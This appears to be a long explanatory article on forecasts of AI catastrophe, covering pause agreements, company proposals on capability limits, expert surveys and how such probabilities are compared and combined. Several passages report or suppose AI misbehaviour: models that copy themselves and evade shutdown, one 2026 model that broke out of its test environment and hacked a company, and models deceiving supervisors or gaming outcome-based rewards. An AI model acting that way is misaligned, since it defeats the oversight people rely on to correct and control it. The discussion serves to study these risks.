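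The full pause in *AI 2040* lasts five years, nearly twice as long as the most durable agreement in the table. It could still hold. In the scenario, each country can destroy the other's new data centres, which might allow a much faster response than restarting research would. The two countries could also limit chip production, which would address the cause directly. But a member of the team behind *AI 2040* gave the deal about a 50% chance of collapsing or weakening significantly, and Gan's model offers one reason why it might.

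His dates depend on payoffs he invented for each country. He also assumes that the follower would always have 12 months to respond if the leader cheated. If growing compute shortened that period too, the agreement would fail earlier. Even when both countries would gain from a pause, they could keep racing because neither expects the other to stop.

Countries have escaped that situation before. The US and the Soviet Union limited their nuclear arsenals, and nearly every country joined the Montreal Protocol to phase out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Gan points out that cooperation is easier when the shared stakes are high and there are few participants, as there would be in a pause between two leading AI powers.

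### What are companies asking for?

People inside the leading companies describe a position much like the one in these models. In "Pacing the Frontier", a July 2026 open letter, employees asked the US government to support international work on ways to control the pace of AI research. They wrote that every company and country faces "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration" (quoted in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*).

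Its signatories include some of the people who set that pace. Fortune (2026) lists Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao among more than 1,200 people. The programmer Simon Willison later recorded 1,324 signatories.

The letter calls for the ability to slow down but not for an actual slowdown, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* makes clear. The letter is good evidence that many insiders think they are in a race they can't leave on their own, but much weaker evidence that their employers would accept a strict limit if a government proposed one.

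OpenAI went further in November. Pachocki proposed on 22 November that developers agree on common limits to capability, and that nobody cross a limit until researchers reach a specified milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. Eight days later, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman published a post that extended the idea. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) summarises its two principles:

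- There should be limits on how much smarter than people AI can become, because even a perfectly aligned system could slip beyond human control. Developers could raise the limits as safety improves.
- Developers should have to show that they have adequate safeguards before they pass each capability threshold.

The post suggests measuring capability partly by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. A model that always gave the correct next word a probability of one in ten would have a perplexity of 10, and a better model would have a lower score. One advantage is that every developer could report the same measure. However, a model's skill at predicting text may not track the abilities that make it dangerous.

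A shared capability limit is much closer to Gan's common rule than the White House Accord is, because it would stop companies from gaining an advantage by crossing the limit first. But Pachocki hadn't said where the first limit should be. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) adds that the proposal doesn't define the safety milestone, explain how to measure it or name anyone to verify it. Without those details, a forecaster can't treat the proposal as a commitment.

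Some companies have voluntarily delayed their own work for safety. OpenAI paused the training and testing of its most capable models in September for safety and security work. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that the company cites the resulting competitive disadvantage as a reason for common standards. Anthropic has delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks to strengthen security and alignment, according to Republic World's *'I Love Technology but I Love People More'*.

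These delays suggest that companies will voluntarily give up some speed, which is more than the simplest version of the prisoner's dilemma predicts. But the six-week delay was shorter than the two months at the bottom of Greenblatt's range for Plan C. It also came before AI had fully automated research, when a company loses less by stopping for six weeks than it would during a takeoff.

### What do foreign policy experts expect?

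In July 2026, the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, published a survey of 350 foreign policy experts on what AI governance would look like in 2035. The results are evidence about the conditions under which safeguards will have to work, but the Council didn't ask whether safeguards would prevent a catastrophe.

More than 80% of CFR's respondents expected governance to be fragmented, and only 5% thought that domestic institutions such as regulators and courts would keep up with AI. The respondents considered a US-China agreement the most likely route to binding rules. These answers make Plan A look unlikely but don't rule it out, since the two countries could reach a deal while laws still differed across the rest of the world.

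The experts were almost evenly split on how many actors would be able to develop the most advanced AI in 2035, with 46% expecting only a few and 54% expecting dozens of states and other groups. A forecaster who agrees with the majority should worry more about racing, and about whether a pause between two countries would be enough.

More than 70% said a serious AI accident was the most likely trigger for change, so many of them expect political will to develop only after a failure. Such an accident could move the world from Plan D towards Plan A, but it would help less if takeoff was already under way and only a few months remained.

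### Could a dangerous rival justify going faster?

Some people defend developing AI quickly because they think somebody worse would otherwise win. Amodei has warned about authoritarian governments building more powerful AI than the US has. The AI Futures Project suspects that the heads of the leading companies understand the dangers of racing but continue because they think Xi Jinping or their rivals would be worse.

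The argument for racing can be sound. Suppose the risk of takeover is 45% if a careful company races, 30% if it slows down and still stays ahead, and 75% if its reckless rival wins. If slowing down gave the rival a 50% chance of winning, the overall risk would be (50% × 30%) + (50% × 75%) = 52.5%. That is higher than 45%, so the careful company should race. If the rival's chance were only 20%, the overall risk would be 39%, and the company should slow down. The two choices are equally risky when the rival has a one-in-three chance of winning.

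Gan's second model gives some support for moving quickly. If one country slows down while the other races, some rules can make the world more dangerous even while making the first country's own development safer. In his example, the monthly limit on risk that looked promising for a single country has this effect, and so does a rule that companies may use only older models for research. Both slow the leader mainly towards the end of takeoff, when the follower can catch up with very capable systems. Requiring companies to reserve minimum shares of compute for safety and customers spreads the delay more evenly and avoids this problem.

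The invented example understates the risk of racing, though, because it assumes that a company that races will win. If the rival still had a 20% chance of winning, the risk from racing would be (80% × 45%) + (20% × 75%) = 51%. Slowing down would then be safer as long as it gave the rival less than about a 47% chance of winning. The example also assumes that the rival's behaviour stays fixed. A rival that hears the same argument will speed up too, leaving both companies less time for safety.

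Racing can even help the rival directly. In Gan's analysis, the follower makes most of its early progress by copying the leader's discoveries, so when the leader makes discoveries faster, the follower has more to copy. Better security would widen the gap without making the leader's own systems more dangerous.

People who fear a foreign dictatorship might accept a higher risk of AI takeover to avoid one, and takeover forecasts don't count the benefit of avoiding it. The AI Futures Project replies that winning the race carries a similar danger. If a company aligned its AI successfully, a handful of people, or possibly one, would control the world's only superintelligent systems for some months. The group agrees that choosing the lesser evil is generally right, but won't recommend a strategy with such a high chance of ending in extinction or global dictatorship. It also doubts the winner would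 use its lead well, because it expects the lead to be small and doesn't expect the company to slow down.

Some insiders have also rejected the argument. In September 2026, Pachocki wrote that "racing forward at all costs seems absurd" to anyone who takes the stakes seriously, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Two days later, the researcher Jacob Coxon announced that he was leaving Anthropic because he didn't want to contribute to its race with OpenAI. Neither claimed that a company could safely stop while its rivals continued, but the case for speed is much weaker when an agreement covers the rivals too.

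## Why do informed people give such different answers?

Greenblatt's estimates range from 7% to 75% because he considers five different futures. Well-informed people can differ even more when they all answer the same question. In February 2026, before that year's Summit on Existential Security, 59 leaders and prominent thinkers in AI safety and related fields answered this survey question: "What is the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100?" Their answers ranged from 5% to 95%, with a median of 25% and a mean of 34%. The middle half ranged from 14% to 50%.

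### How far apart are the groups?

The table compares the safety leaders with the 2,778 AI researchers whom Grace and colleagues surveyed, and with participants in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. *Forecasting existential risks* (Karger, 2023) describes the tournament, which had 169 forecasters. The two any-cause figures come from *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*.

| Group | Date | Event | Median |
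|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety leaders | February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, from any cause | 25% |
| AI researchers | October 2023 | An extremely bad long-run outcome, such as extinction, once machines outperform people at every task | 5% |
| AI researchers | October 2023 | AI causes extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 5% or 10%, depending on the wording |
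| Tournament's AI experts | June–October 2022 | AI causes extinction by 2100 | 3% |
| Tournament's superforecasters | June–October 2022 | AI causes extinction by 2100 | 0.38% |
| Tournament's experts in all fields | June–October 2022 | Extinction by 2100, from any cause | 6% |
| Tournament's superforecasters | June–October 2022 | Extinction by 2100, from any cause | 1% |

The safety leaders' question doesn't mention AI, so their 25% is best compared with the tournament's 6% and 1%. Even that comparison is inexact, because only the safety leaders were asked about disempowerment, and they disagreed about what it meant. One put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of disempowerment. Another didn't count a future as disempowerment if people's considered preferences still had a major influence on it.

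Between 38% and 51% of the AI researchers gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction, depending on the question. The share was 47% among those asked about AI causing extinction or disempowerment in any way, and 51% among those asked only about people failing to control AI. The second event is part of the first, so its share should have been no higher. The gap is small enough to be due to chance, but it suggests that many respondents didn't have a firm number in mind.

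Some safety researchers are much more pessimistic than any of these medians. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026), Geoffrey Irving puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50%. Irving was chief scientist at the UK's AI Security Institute and previously worked at OpenAI and DeepMind. He doesn't claim the figure is precise, and he gives it partly to convey that several basic disputes about AI safety are unresolved.

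### Do worried people go into safety work?

People who think AI is dangerous are more likely to choose a career in making it safe, and that alone could produce a large gap between the risk estimates of safety leaders and those of other AI researchers. Suppose 10% of AI researchers put the risk at 30% and the other 90% put it at 3%. If the first group is twenty times as likely to go into safety, they make up 69% of safety researchers. The median estimate is then 3% across the whole field and 30% in safety, even though nobody has changed their mind.

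The summit's guest list also limited who answered. Critics said the organisers had invited mostly one cluster of like-minded people and had promoted memos arguing for some of the priorities that the survey then found. The organisers accepted that an event about existential risk attracts people who worry about it, but thought many respondents had answered before reading the memos. The groups that one critic considered separate from this cluster include academic machine learning researchers, who tend to be less worried, and campaigners for a pause, who tend to be more worried. A broader guest list might therefore have widened the spread of answers without lowering the median much.

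Selection bias is a smaller problem in the survey by Grace and colleagues. They invited people who had published at six leading AI venues, paid them to take part and revealed little about the subject beforehand. Only 15% responded, but the researchers looked for signs of bias and found none large enough to change the results much. About 10% of respondents said they had thought extensively about the social impacts of smarter-than-human AI, so the sample doesn't consist mainly of advocates.

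Selection explains little of the disagreement within a group. All the safety leaders had chosen to work on existential risk, yet nine of them gave 70% or more while others gave 5%. Those who expected AGI sooner tended to give higher risks, but the correlation was only −0.25, so timelines account for about 6% of the variation.

We can't tell who is right from selection either. People may go into safety because they are already worried, or they may become worried by studying it. Spending time with like-minded colleagues can also distort people's sense of what others think. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that the tournament participants most worried about AI overestimated how worried other people were.

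### Are the optimists unfamiliar with the arguments?

Many safety researchers suspect that their critics haven't read the arguments. Field (2025) tested this in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* by asking 111 AI experts how well they knew some of AI safety's main concepts and whether they agreed with nine statements about AI. About two-thirds were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were safety researchers.

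The answers formed two loose clusters. Some experts saw AI as a controllable tool. They tended to think that future systems would have no goals of their own, that people could switch off a system that misbehaved, and that others exaggerated the risk of catastrophe. The rest saw advanced AI as an agent that might resist control and were more likely to expect it to develop a drive to preserve itself.

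The next table shows how familiarity with three concepts correlated with the "tool" beliefs. A correlation of 0 means no linear relationship, and −1 means a perfect linear relationship in which belief falls as familiarity rises. Scalable oversight means supervising AI systems as they become more capable than their supervisors. Instrumental convergence is the idea that systems with very different goals will pursue some of the same intermediate goals, such as staying switched on.

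| Familiarity with | Catastrophic risks are overstated | We can always turn AI off | AI will be a tool without its own goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| The alignment problem | −0.10 | −0.12 | −0.11 |
| Scalable oversight | −0.21 | −0.25 | −0.18 |
| Instrumental convergence | −0.23 | −0.30 | −0.19 |

These correlations are all in the direction safety researchers would expect, but they are weak. The largest, −0.30, accounts for 9% of the variation in answers. Familiarity with instrumental convergence accounts for about 5% of the variation in whether people thought the risks were overstated.

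Even that may be too generous, because safety researchers know the terms and also worry about the risks. On a scale from 1 to 5, their average agreement that the risks were overstated was 1.57, compared with 3.27 for academics. Field's published averages imply a correlation of about −0.4 between being a safety researcher and holding this belief, which is stronger than any in the table. They also imply that only seven safety researchers rated the statements, so a few people who chose a career in safety could account for much of the apparent effect of knowing the arguments.

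Field also gave each participant one of four short passages to read. Three warned about advanced technology, and the fourth was a news article about AI that didn't mention existential risk. Opinions barely moved, and the warnings had no detectably greater effect than the news article. This is only mild evidence against the familiarity explanation, because a few minutes' reading is a poor substitute for years in a field, and only 87 people reached the final third of the survey.

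Grace and colleagues also found that researchers who had thought more about AI risk gave higher estimates of extremely bad outcomes. But, as in Field's survey, these researchers may have worried first and read about the risk afterwards. Unfamiliarity might better explain why experts give inconsistent answers. In Field's survey, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks were overstated, so at least 20% must have agreed with both.

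### Two groups that understood each other and still disagreed

A better test is to make both sides learn the arguments. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports on an "adversarial collaboration", in which people who disagree work together to find out why. The Forecasting Research Institute recruited 11 sceptics and 11 people concerned about AI. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, and all 11 had put the chance of AI-caused extinction below 1% in the tournament. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject well.

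For eight weeks in April and May 2023, the sceptics and the concerned participants read background material, debated on a forum and held video calls in which each person had to summarise an opponent's views. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. Both groups forecast whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as extinction or a collapse that kept humanity's population or economy tiny for a million years.

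| | Median at the start | Median at the end | Range at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned participants | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

Two months of debate did little to change participants' forecasts. At the end, the most worried sceptic still gave a lower figure than the least worried member of the concerned group. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, but three of them said this was because governments and the public had started to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4. Another moved some probability from existential catastrophe to an AI takeover that civilisation would survive, which is not a much more hopeful view of safeguards.

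Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the disagreement. In a survey at the end, each side's summary of the other's best arguments mostly matched what the other side had written. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary pointed out the exception. The sceptics left out the argument that the concerned participants had listed first, which was that survival required many things to go right.

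The sceptics also thought a catastrophe short of extinction was unlikely, so they weren't just expecting a few people to survive in remote places. Their median forecast that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100 was 1%, compared with 32% for the other group.

### What evidence would change their minds?

The participants also looked for "cruxes", questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their forecasts for 2100. A good crux has to be uncertain as well as important. If an event would multiply someone's estimate by ten but has almost no chance of happening, that person can't expect to learn much by waiting to see whether it happens.

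The next table gives some of the median answers. The concerned group's overall estimate was 20–25% during the project, and the sceptics' was about 0.1%.

| Event by 2030 | Concerned: chance of event | Concerned: risk if it happens | Sceptics: chance of event | Sceptics: risk if it happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 25% | 25% | 1% | 1% |
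| At least three of five named alignment researchers say their risk estimate has halved | 20% | 6% | 3% | 0.10% |
| Experts agree that a theoretical solution to alignment should work | 5% | 2% | 5% | 0.10% |
| International agreements stop AI capability research for at least six months | 5% | 9% | 3% | 0.09% |
| The US requires testing before AI systems are deployed | 80% | 21% | 10% | 0.10% |
| Two major powers are officially at war for a year | 11.5% | 40% | 2% | 0.20% |

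The question about copying and evading shutdown would bring the groups closest together. Learning the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, roughly 5%. Several surprising events together might narrow the gap more, but the researchers didn't ask about combinations.

Part of the reason is mathematical. Someone who now puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently think there is more than a 10% chance that they will later put it at 1%, because that chance alone would put their current estimate above 0.1%. A confident forecaster therefore has to expect most future evidence to change their estimate very little.

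Concerned participants thought that solving alignment would remove nearly all the danger, while the sceptics' median estimate didn't change, presumably because they never thought an unsolved alignment problem was likely to kill everyone. Mandatory testing changed neither group's median, but participants may still have thought testing useful. A law might reduce the risk directly but also be a sign that AI had become dangerous enough for politicians to act, and those two effects could cancel out.

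The sceptics generally found theoretical arguments unconvincing and wanted evidence of real AI systems behaving dangerously. In 2026, an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment and hacked another company. This is the kind of evidence they wanted, but it meets only part of the test in the first row.

Each group's most informative question was whether people it already trusted would change their minds. The sceptics would have raised their median to 1% if superforecasters as a group had come to put the risk of AI-caused extinction at 5% or more. They wouldn't have changed it at all if alignment researchers had changed their minds. Relying on trusted people could be a sensible way to use others' knowledge, but it also makes it harder for outside evidence to influence either group.

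### Agreement about the next thousand years

The two groups were much closer about the distant future. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in over 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. Both groups also estimated the chance of a wider set of disasters over the next thousand years, in which AI causes extinction, misaligned AI halves the population, or AI makes people's lives miserable. The sceptics' median was 30% and the concerned group's was 40%.

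Most of the remaining disagreement was about timing. The concerned group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the sceptics by 2450. The sceptics' 30%, if spread evenly over a thousand years, is about 3.5% per century. The concerned group put most of its 40% before 2100.

The sceptics think that people have centuries to improve safeguards, which is a view about takeoff more than about alignment. They don't all believe that safeguards will last. Most expected AI to surpass people at most cognitive work by 2100, but some argued that a long tail of tasks would still need humans, and that AI would need strong physical as well as cognitive abilities to do severe harm. Anyone persuaded by the AI Futures Project's takeoff of a year or two would have to move much of the sceptics' own 30% to earlier dates.

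### Different starting points

Rosenberg and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to broader views of how the world works. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly and that people are hard to wipe out. The concerned participants started from what has happened to less intelligent species, such as the large mammals that died out on most continents after humans arrived. Sceptics therefore need strong evidence to raise their estimate from 0.1% to 1%, while concerned participants need strong evidence that AI will be an exception to the pattern they see.

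The sceptics also doubted that an argument with many steps could predict the future, whereas the concerned group gave such arguments more weight. One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary objected that this counts as a difference in world view only if the concerned participants reason the same way about other subjects. If they trust such arguments only about AI, the reader suggested, they might just be attached to the conclusion. Another reader thought the difference came from each group's position in the debate, because people who predict a break with history need a theory of why it will happen, while their opponents can point to the past.

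In a third comment, a reader questioned the forecasters' motives. Safety researchers have a reason to believe they are right, because that would make their work some of the most important in history. Superforecasters would lose little by raising their estimates from 0.1% to 2%, and the reader took their refusal to do so as a strong sign that the arguments were weak. But superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that were resolved within a year or two, often by assuming that things would stay much the same. That assumption could fail if AI breaks with the past.

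Karger and colleagues suggest that when nobody will check a forecast for decades, people on both sides can look for evidence that confirms what they already think without much risk of embarrassment. Consistent with this, the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years. But they might also have forecast this way because they believe the danger will arrive only with much more capable systems, so the pattern doesn't show which explanation is right.

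### The case that safeguards will be enough

The more persuasive case for optimism starts from how developers train AI. A few optimists instead think any sufficiently intelligent system would adopt good values, but that is a weak basis for confidence because intelligence might be compatible with almost any goal.

A language model first learns to predict enormous amounts of human writing, and so picks up human concepts, probably including the idea of doing what a supervisor would want. Developers then use reinforcement learning to reward good answers and actions. This training may only need to point the model towards a concept it already has. The model could also earn rewards by deceiving the supervisor, but that is difficult if developers carry out even basic audits, and it conflicts with other habits the model has learned. Developers can also reward each step of the work instead of only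 the result, which leaves less room for cheating. Nothing in this process obviously produces a system with ambitious goals of its own.

Ordinary incentives help too. Customers don't want AI that ignores instructions, companies don't want to be sued, and many of their employees care about safety. When harm is visible, governments usually respond. On this view, much of the necessary safety work will happen without extraordinary effort.

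Problems may also appear while they are still small enough to fix. Weak systems will try to deceive people before strong ones do, and will do it badly. Developers can learn from each failure, as engineers did with other dangerous technologies. One sceptic in the adversarial collaboration said AI experts underrated "the merit of very good but not perfect guardrails". For example, if three independent safeguards each stop 80% of dangerous actions, fewer than 1% will get past all three.

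Several useful safeguards need no breakthrough. Developers can train AI systems to argue that other systems are dangerous, and have people check a sample of the arguments in depth. They can search for inputs that make a model misbehave, or use signs of dishonesty inside the model to train it. These methods might fail on a superintelligence but work on AI that is roughly as capable as people. Trustworthy systems at that level could then outnumber untrustworthy ones and help catch them. They could also do a great deal of alignment research, find security holes before attackers do, or demonstrate the danger clearly enough to make governments act.

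People could avoid an AI catastrophe without handling AI well. Safety measures with obvious gaps can still prevent one, and each improvement makes success a little more likely. Most successful projects look chaotic from the inside, and the world eradicated smallpox and has avoided nuclear war since 1945 despite many mistakes.

### What the pessimists reply

Some people who make this case claim only that there is more than a 10% chance of avoiding an AI takeover even if safety research barely grows. That is a good answer to anyone who considers disaster almost certain, but it is also consistent with Irving's 50%. The sceptics' 0.1% rests on further claims, such as that killing everyone is very hard. Those claims are reasons to doubt that failed safeguards would lead to extinction, but they don't show that safeguards are likely to work.

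The argument about training was also stronger when developers used only a little reinforcement learning. They now use much more, often rewarding a model for the outcome of a long task without checking the individual steps. This gives the model more opportunity to learn tricks that look like success. In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers about a version of this problem, the warning that with advanced AI "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". Of those who answered, 54% called it a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, and 57% thought it was harder than other problems in AI.

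Market incentives work best when a harm is visible and the company responsible has to pay for it. They are much weaker when a disaster is rare or happens years after the company has profited from the product. One concerned participant in the adversarial collaboration argued that leading companies were already failing to take many straightforward precautions.

Early warnings help only if people can recognise them and have time to respond. In the 2023 survey, 61% of AI researchers thought it unlikely or very unlikely that users in 2028 would be able to learn the true reasons for a typical leading model's decisions. The optimists' plan also needs a period in which AI is about as capable as people, so that people can put trustworthy systems to work. The survey gives some support to this part of the plan, since the median respondent saw only a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than people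 at every profession within two years of machines outperforming them at every task, though this rose to 60% within thirty years. Under the AI Futures Project's forecasts, however, the period when AI and people are about equally capable could last only months.

Attack may be easier than defence, so aligned systems may not be able to prevent serious harm even if they outnumber misaligned ones. One misaligned system that can design a pathogen might do more damage than thousands of aligned ones can prevent.

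Optimists sometimes grant that each of three main objections is plausible but less than 50% likely: AI could quickly surpass human level, even human-level AI might have dangerous goals, and a few bad systems could defeat many good ones. If each objection had a 40% chance of being right, and they were independent, the chance that at least one was right would be 78%. If they were either all right or all wrong, it would be 40%. A correct objection doesn't guarantee a catastrophe, but anyone who wants to be confident in safeguards has to consider the objections together instead of dismissing them one at a time.

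Irving doesn't think the two sides can settle these disputes before it is too late to change course, and he wants to pause AI development now. An optimist could reply that a pause would delay AI's benefits to avoid a danger that ordinary safeguards might prevent. But not every sceptic would reply this way, since one participant in the sceptical group thought a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity called for the same policies as a 25% chance.

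## When can two of these probabilities be compared, and how far can they be trusted?

Two probabilities can be compared directly when they concern the same catastrophe, cover the same period, rest on the same assumptions and use the same statistic, such as a median or a mean. Any gap between them then mostly reflects differences between the people who answered, which is usually what the reader wants to know. The table applies these checks to four figures from earlier sections.

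| Forecast | Catastrophe | Period | Assumption | Statistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 tournament's AI experts: 3% | AI causes human extinction | By 2100 | None | Median |
| 2022 tournament's superforecasters: 0.38% | AI causes human extinction | By 2100 | None | Median |
| Expert panel: 10% | AI kills over a tenth of humanity within five years | By 2100 | Rapid AI progress | Median |
| MIT study, dangerous capabilities: 12% | Over a million deaths, over $100 billion in losses, or similar | By September 2030 | Pragmatic mitigations | Mean |

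Of the six possible pairs, only the tournament's expert and superforecaster figures pass every check, so the eightfold gap between them is a real disagreement. The panel's 10% fails two checks against either tournament figure, because it covers a smaller disaster and is conditional on rapid progress. The MIT study's 12% fails all four checks against each of the other three figures, so it isn't evidence that the MIT respondents were more worried than the tournament's experts.

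A failed check doesn't always make a comparison useless. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the tournament's AI forecasts with the Forecasting Research Institute, reports that participants also forecast the panel's kind of catastrophe, the death of more than a tenth of humanity. The AI experts put it at 12% by 2100 and the superforecasters at 2.13%. Only the assumption about progress now differs. The panel's median expert said 10% with rapid progress and 2% with slow progress, and if moderate progress falls somewhere in between, the panel's overall figure should too. So the tournament's AI experts were probably more worried than the panel's experts, though not by much if the panel expects rapid progress. (The two groups also answered almost four years apart.)

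Other pairs of probabilities can be compared by logic alone. AI can't cause extinction without killing a tenth of humanity, so a person's forecast that it will kill that many should be at least as high as their forecast of extinction, unless they expect people to die out very slowly. Similarly, a forecast that something will happen by 2100 should be at least as high as the same person's forecast that it will happen by 2050.

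Tables of well-known estimates are especially easy to misread because they can put probabilities of different events side by side. Hadshar lists several estimates beside the tournament's extinction forecasts, from 0.0005% to the philosopher Toby Ord's 10%. Ord's estimate is for the destruction of humanity's long-term potential by 2120, while Carlsmith's 5%, in the same list, is for an AI takeover by 2070 that might leave most people alive. Hadshar's notes explain these differences, but people who copy the table tend to leave the notes out.

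### How much can a small change in the question matter?

After the tournament, some participants answered a follow-up survey in which they assumed that AGI would arrive by 2070. The table compares their answers with their own tournament forecasts.

| | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes extinction by 2100 | 0.225% | 2% |
| Extinction by 2100, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 1% | 6% |
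| Extinction by 2200, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 3% | 7% |

The experts' forecast is about nine times the superforecasters' in the top row but a little over twice theirs in the bottom row. Someone could therefore make the groups look far apart or close together by choosing which row to quote.

Hadshar concludes that superforecasters more than quadrupled their forecasts when they assumed AGI. That may be too strong, because the follow-up question was about human extinction and didn't specify AI as the cause. Without assuming AGI, the tournament's superforecasters had put the probability of extinction from any cause by 2100 at 1%. The assumption might therefore have quadrupled their forecast or hardly changed it.

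The answer format also affects forecasts, especially of tiny probabilities. In a 2023 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, respondents who gave the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage had a median of 5%. When respondents answered in the form "1 in X" and saw examples such as the odds of a lightning strike, the median was about 1 in 15 million, or about 750,000 times lower.

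### Mean, median or something else?

Researchers also have to combine many answers into one figure, and their choice of method matters most when a few answers are far from the rest. Hanania, a political commentator, discusses a December 2024 survey that asked researchers the chance of extinction or extreme disempowerment. A quarter of the answers were 1% or less, the median was 10%, and a quarter were 25% or more, with some as high as 100%.

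Suppose five forecasters answer 0.1%, 1%, 10%, 25% and 90%, which gives the same quartiles. The median is 10%, and the mean is about 25% (126.1% ÷ 5).

Bates used the geometric mean of the odds for his headline figure. Each probability p is converted to odds of p ÷ (1 − p), so the five answers become 0.001, 0.0101, 0.111, 0.333 and 9. Their product is about 0.0000034, and the fifth root of that is 0.080. Converting this back to a probability gives 0.080 ÷ 1.080, or about 7%.

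So the same five people can produce a headline of 7%, 10% or 25%. The next table changes one answer at a time.

| Answers | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original five | 25% | 10% | 7% |
| The lowest falls from 0.1% to 0.0001% | 25% | 10% | 2% |
| The highest rises from 90% to 99.9% | 27% | 10% | 17% |

Neither change affects the median, and the mean barely moves. The geometric mean moves a lot because it is sensitive to the difference between one in a thousand and one in a million. A single answer of 100% would push it to 100% whatever everyone else said, so anyone using it on Hanania's survey would have to remove or adjust the 100% answers.

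The best way to combine the probabilities depends on why people disagree. If one of the five understands the problem and nobody knows which, the mean makes sense, for the same reason that one person unsure between several probabilities should average them. If everyone has a different piece of the evidence, the geometric mean may combine those pieces better. The median protects well against careless answers, but it also doesn't reflect how worried the most worried people are.

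Mixing statistics can create or hide a disagreement. The AI safety leaders surveyed in 2026 had a median of 25% and a mean of 34%, while the AI researchers surveyed in 2023 had a median of 5% and a mean of 9%. The leaders' figure is five times the researchers' if both are medians, and about four times if both are means. Comparing the leaders' mean with the researchers' median makes it nearly seven times. (Their questions differed too, so even the matched comparisons are rough.)

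### Why isn't a conditional forecast the effect of a policy?

Slowing down might reduce the risk by only five percentage points, even if a forecaster puts the risk at 39% in a fast takeoff and 16% in a slow one, a difference of 23 points.

Suppose the leading countries are equally likely to be cooperative or hostile, and takeoff is slow in 80% of cooperative futures and 20% of hostile ones. Suppose also that a slow takeoff lowers the risk from 15% to 10% if the countries are cooperative, and from 45% to 40% if they are hostile. Most slow takeoffs then happen in cooperative futures, so the risk in a slow takeoff is (80% × 10%) + (20% × 40%) = 16%. Most fast ones happen in hostile futures, so the risk in a fast takeoff is (20% × 15%) + (80% × 45%) = 39%. Cooperation accounts for 18 of the 23 percentage points between them, so a government that slowed AI without improving relations would lower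 the risk by only 5 points.

The gap can also understate a policy's effect, or even have the wrong sign. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, use the example of mask mandates during the Covid-19 pandemic. Governments are most likely to require masks when many people are dying. A forecaster could therefore predict more deaths with a mandate than without one, even if she is sure that masks save lives.

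A law requiring safety tests for AI could produce the same pattern. Suppose AI is equally likely to turn out alarming or mild, and governments pass the law in 80% of alarming futures and 20% of mild ones. The law cuts the risk from 60% to 40% in alarming futures and from 10% to 5% in mild ones. The conditional forecasts are then 33% with the law and 20% without it, so the law seems to add 13 points of risk even though it lowers the risk in both kinds of future.

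Greenblatt's estimates for his five plans can be misread in the same way. A world whose governments sign a strong AI treaty probably differs from today's in many other ways, so the gap between his 7% and 75% doesn't measure the effect a treaty would have if imposed on today's world.

Karger and colleagues address this by asking what would happen if a government adopted the policy immediately, with everything else the same at first. Forecasters then don't have to work out what kind of crisis led to the policy. The difference between their answer and a baseline forecast is an estimate of the policy's effect. The timing matters because nobody can yet describe the conditions a policy would face if it started in a year.

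This works well for a testing law, which a legislature could pass soon. It works badly for a slow takeoff or for trust between the US and China, because nobody can bring those about quickly, and the steps needed to do so would also change many other things.

### Do low forecasts already assume that governments will act?

An unconditional forecast includes the forecaster's guess about how people will respond to the danger. Some teams in the 2022 tournament argued that the risk was low because governments would regulate AI successfully, or because people would see the danger and refuse to let AI control critical systems. One of Hanania's readers pointed out that it therefore makes no sense to cite such forecasts as a reason not to regulate.

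Suppose a forecaster thinks there is an 80% chance that governments will act, and puts the risk at 1% if they do and 20% if they don't. Her overall forecast is (80% × 1%) + (20% × 20%) = 4.8%. If a minister reads this figure and decides that no action is necessary, the forecaster's estimate of the risk becomes 20%.

It also makes the policy look less effective than it is. Immediate action lowers the risk by 3.8 points, from 4.8% to 1%, but by 19 points compared with never acting. Karger and colleagues note this problem in a footnote and suggest also asking for the risk if the government doesn't adopt the policy immediately. That wouldn't fully solve the problem here, because the government might still adopt the policy later.

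### The dispute over the expert panel's 23%

The Forecasting Research Institute asked experts on its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) what percentage of panelists would choose the slow, moderate or rapid scenario as the best match at the end of 2030. The average answer for "rapid" was 23%. In late 2025, the institute reported this as the chance experts gave that "rapid" would best describe AI progress by 2030, although it hadn't asked them for that probability.

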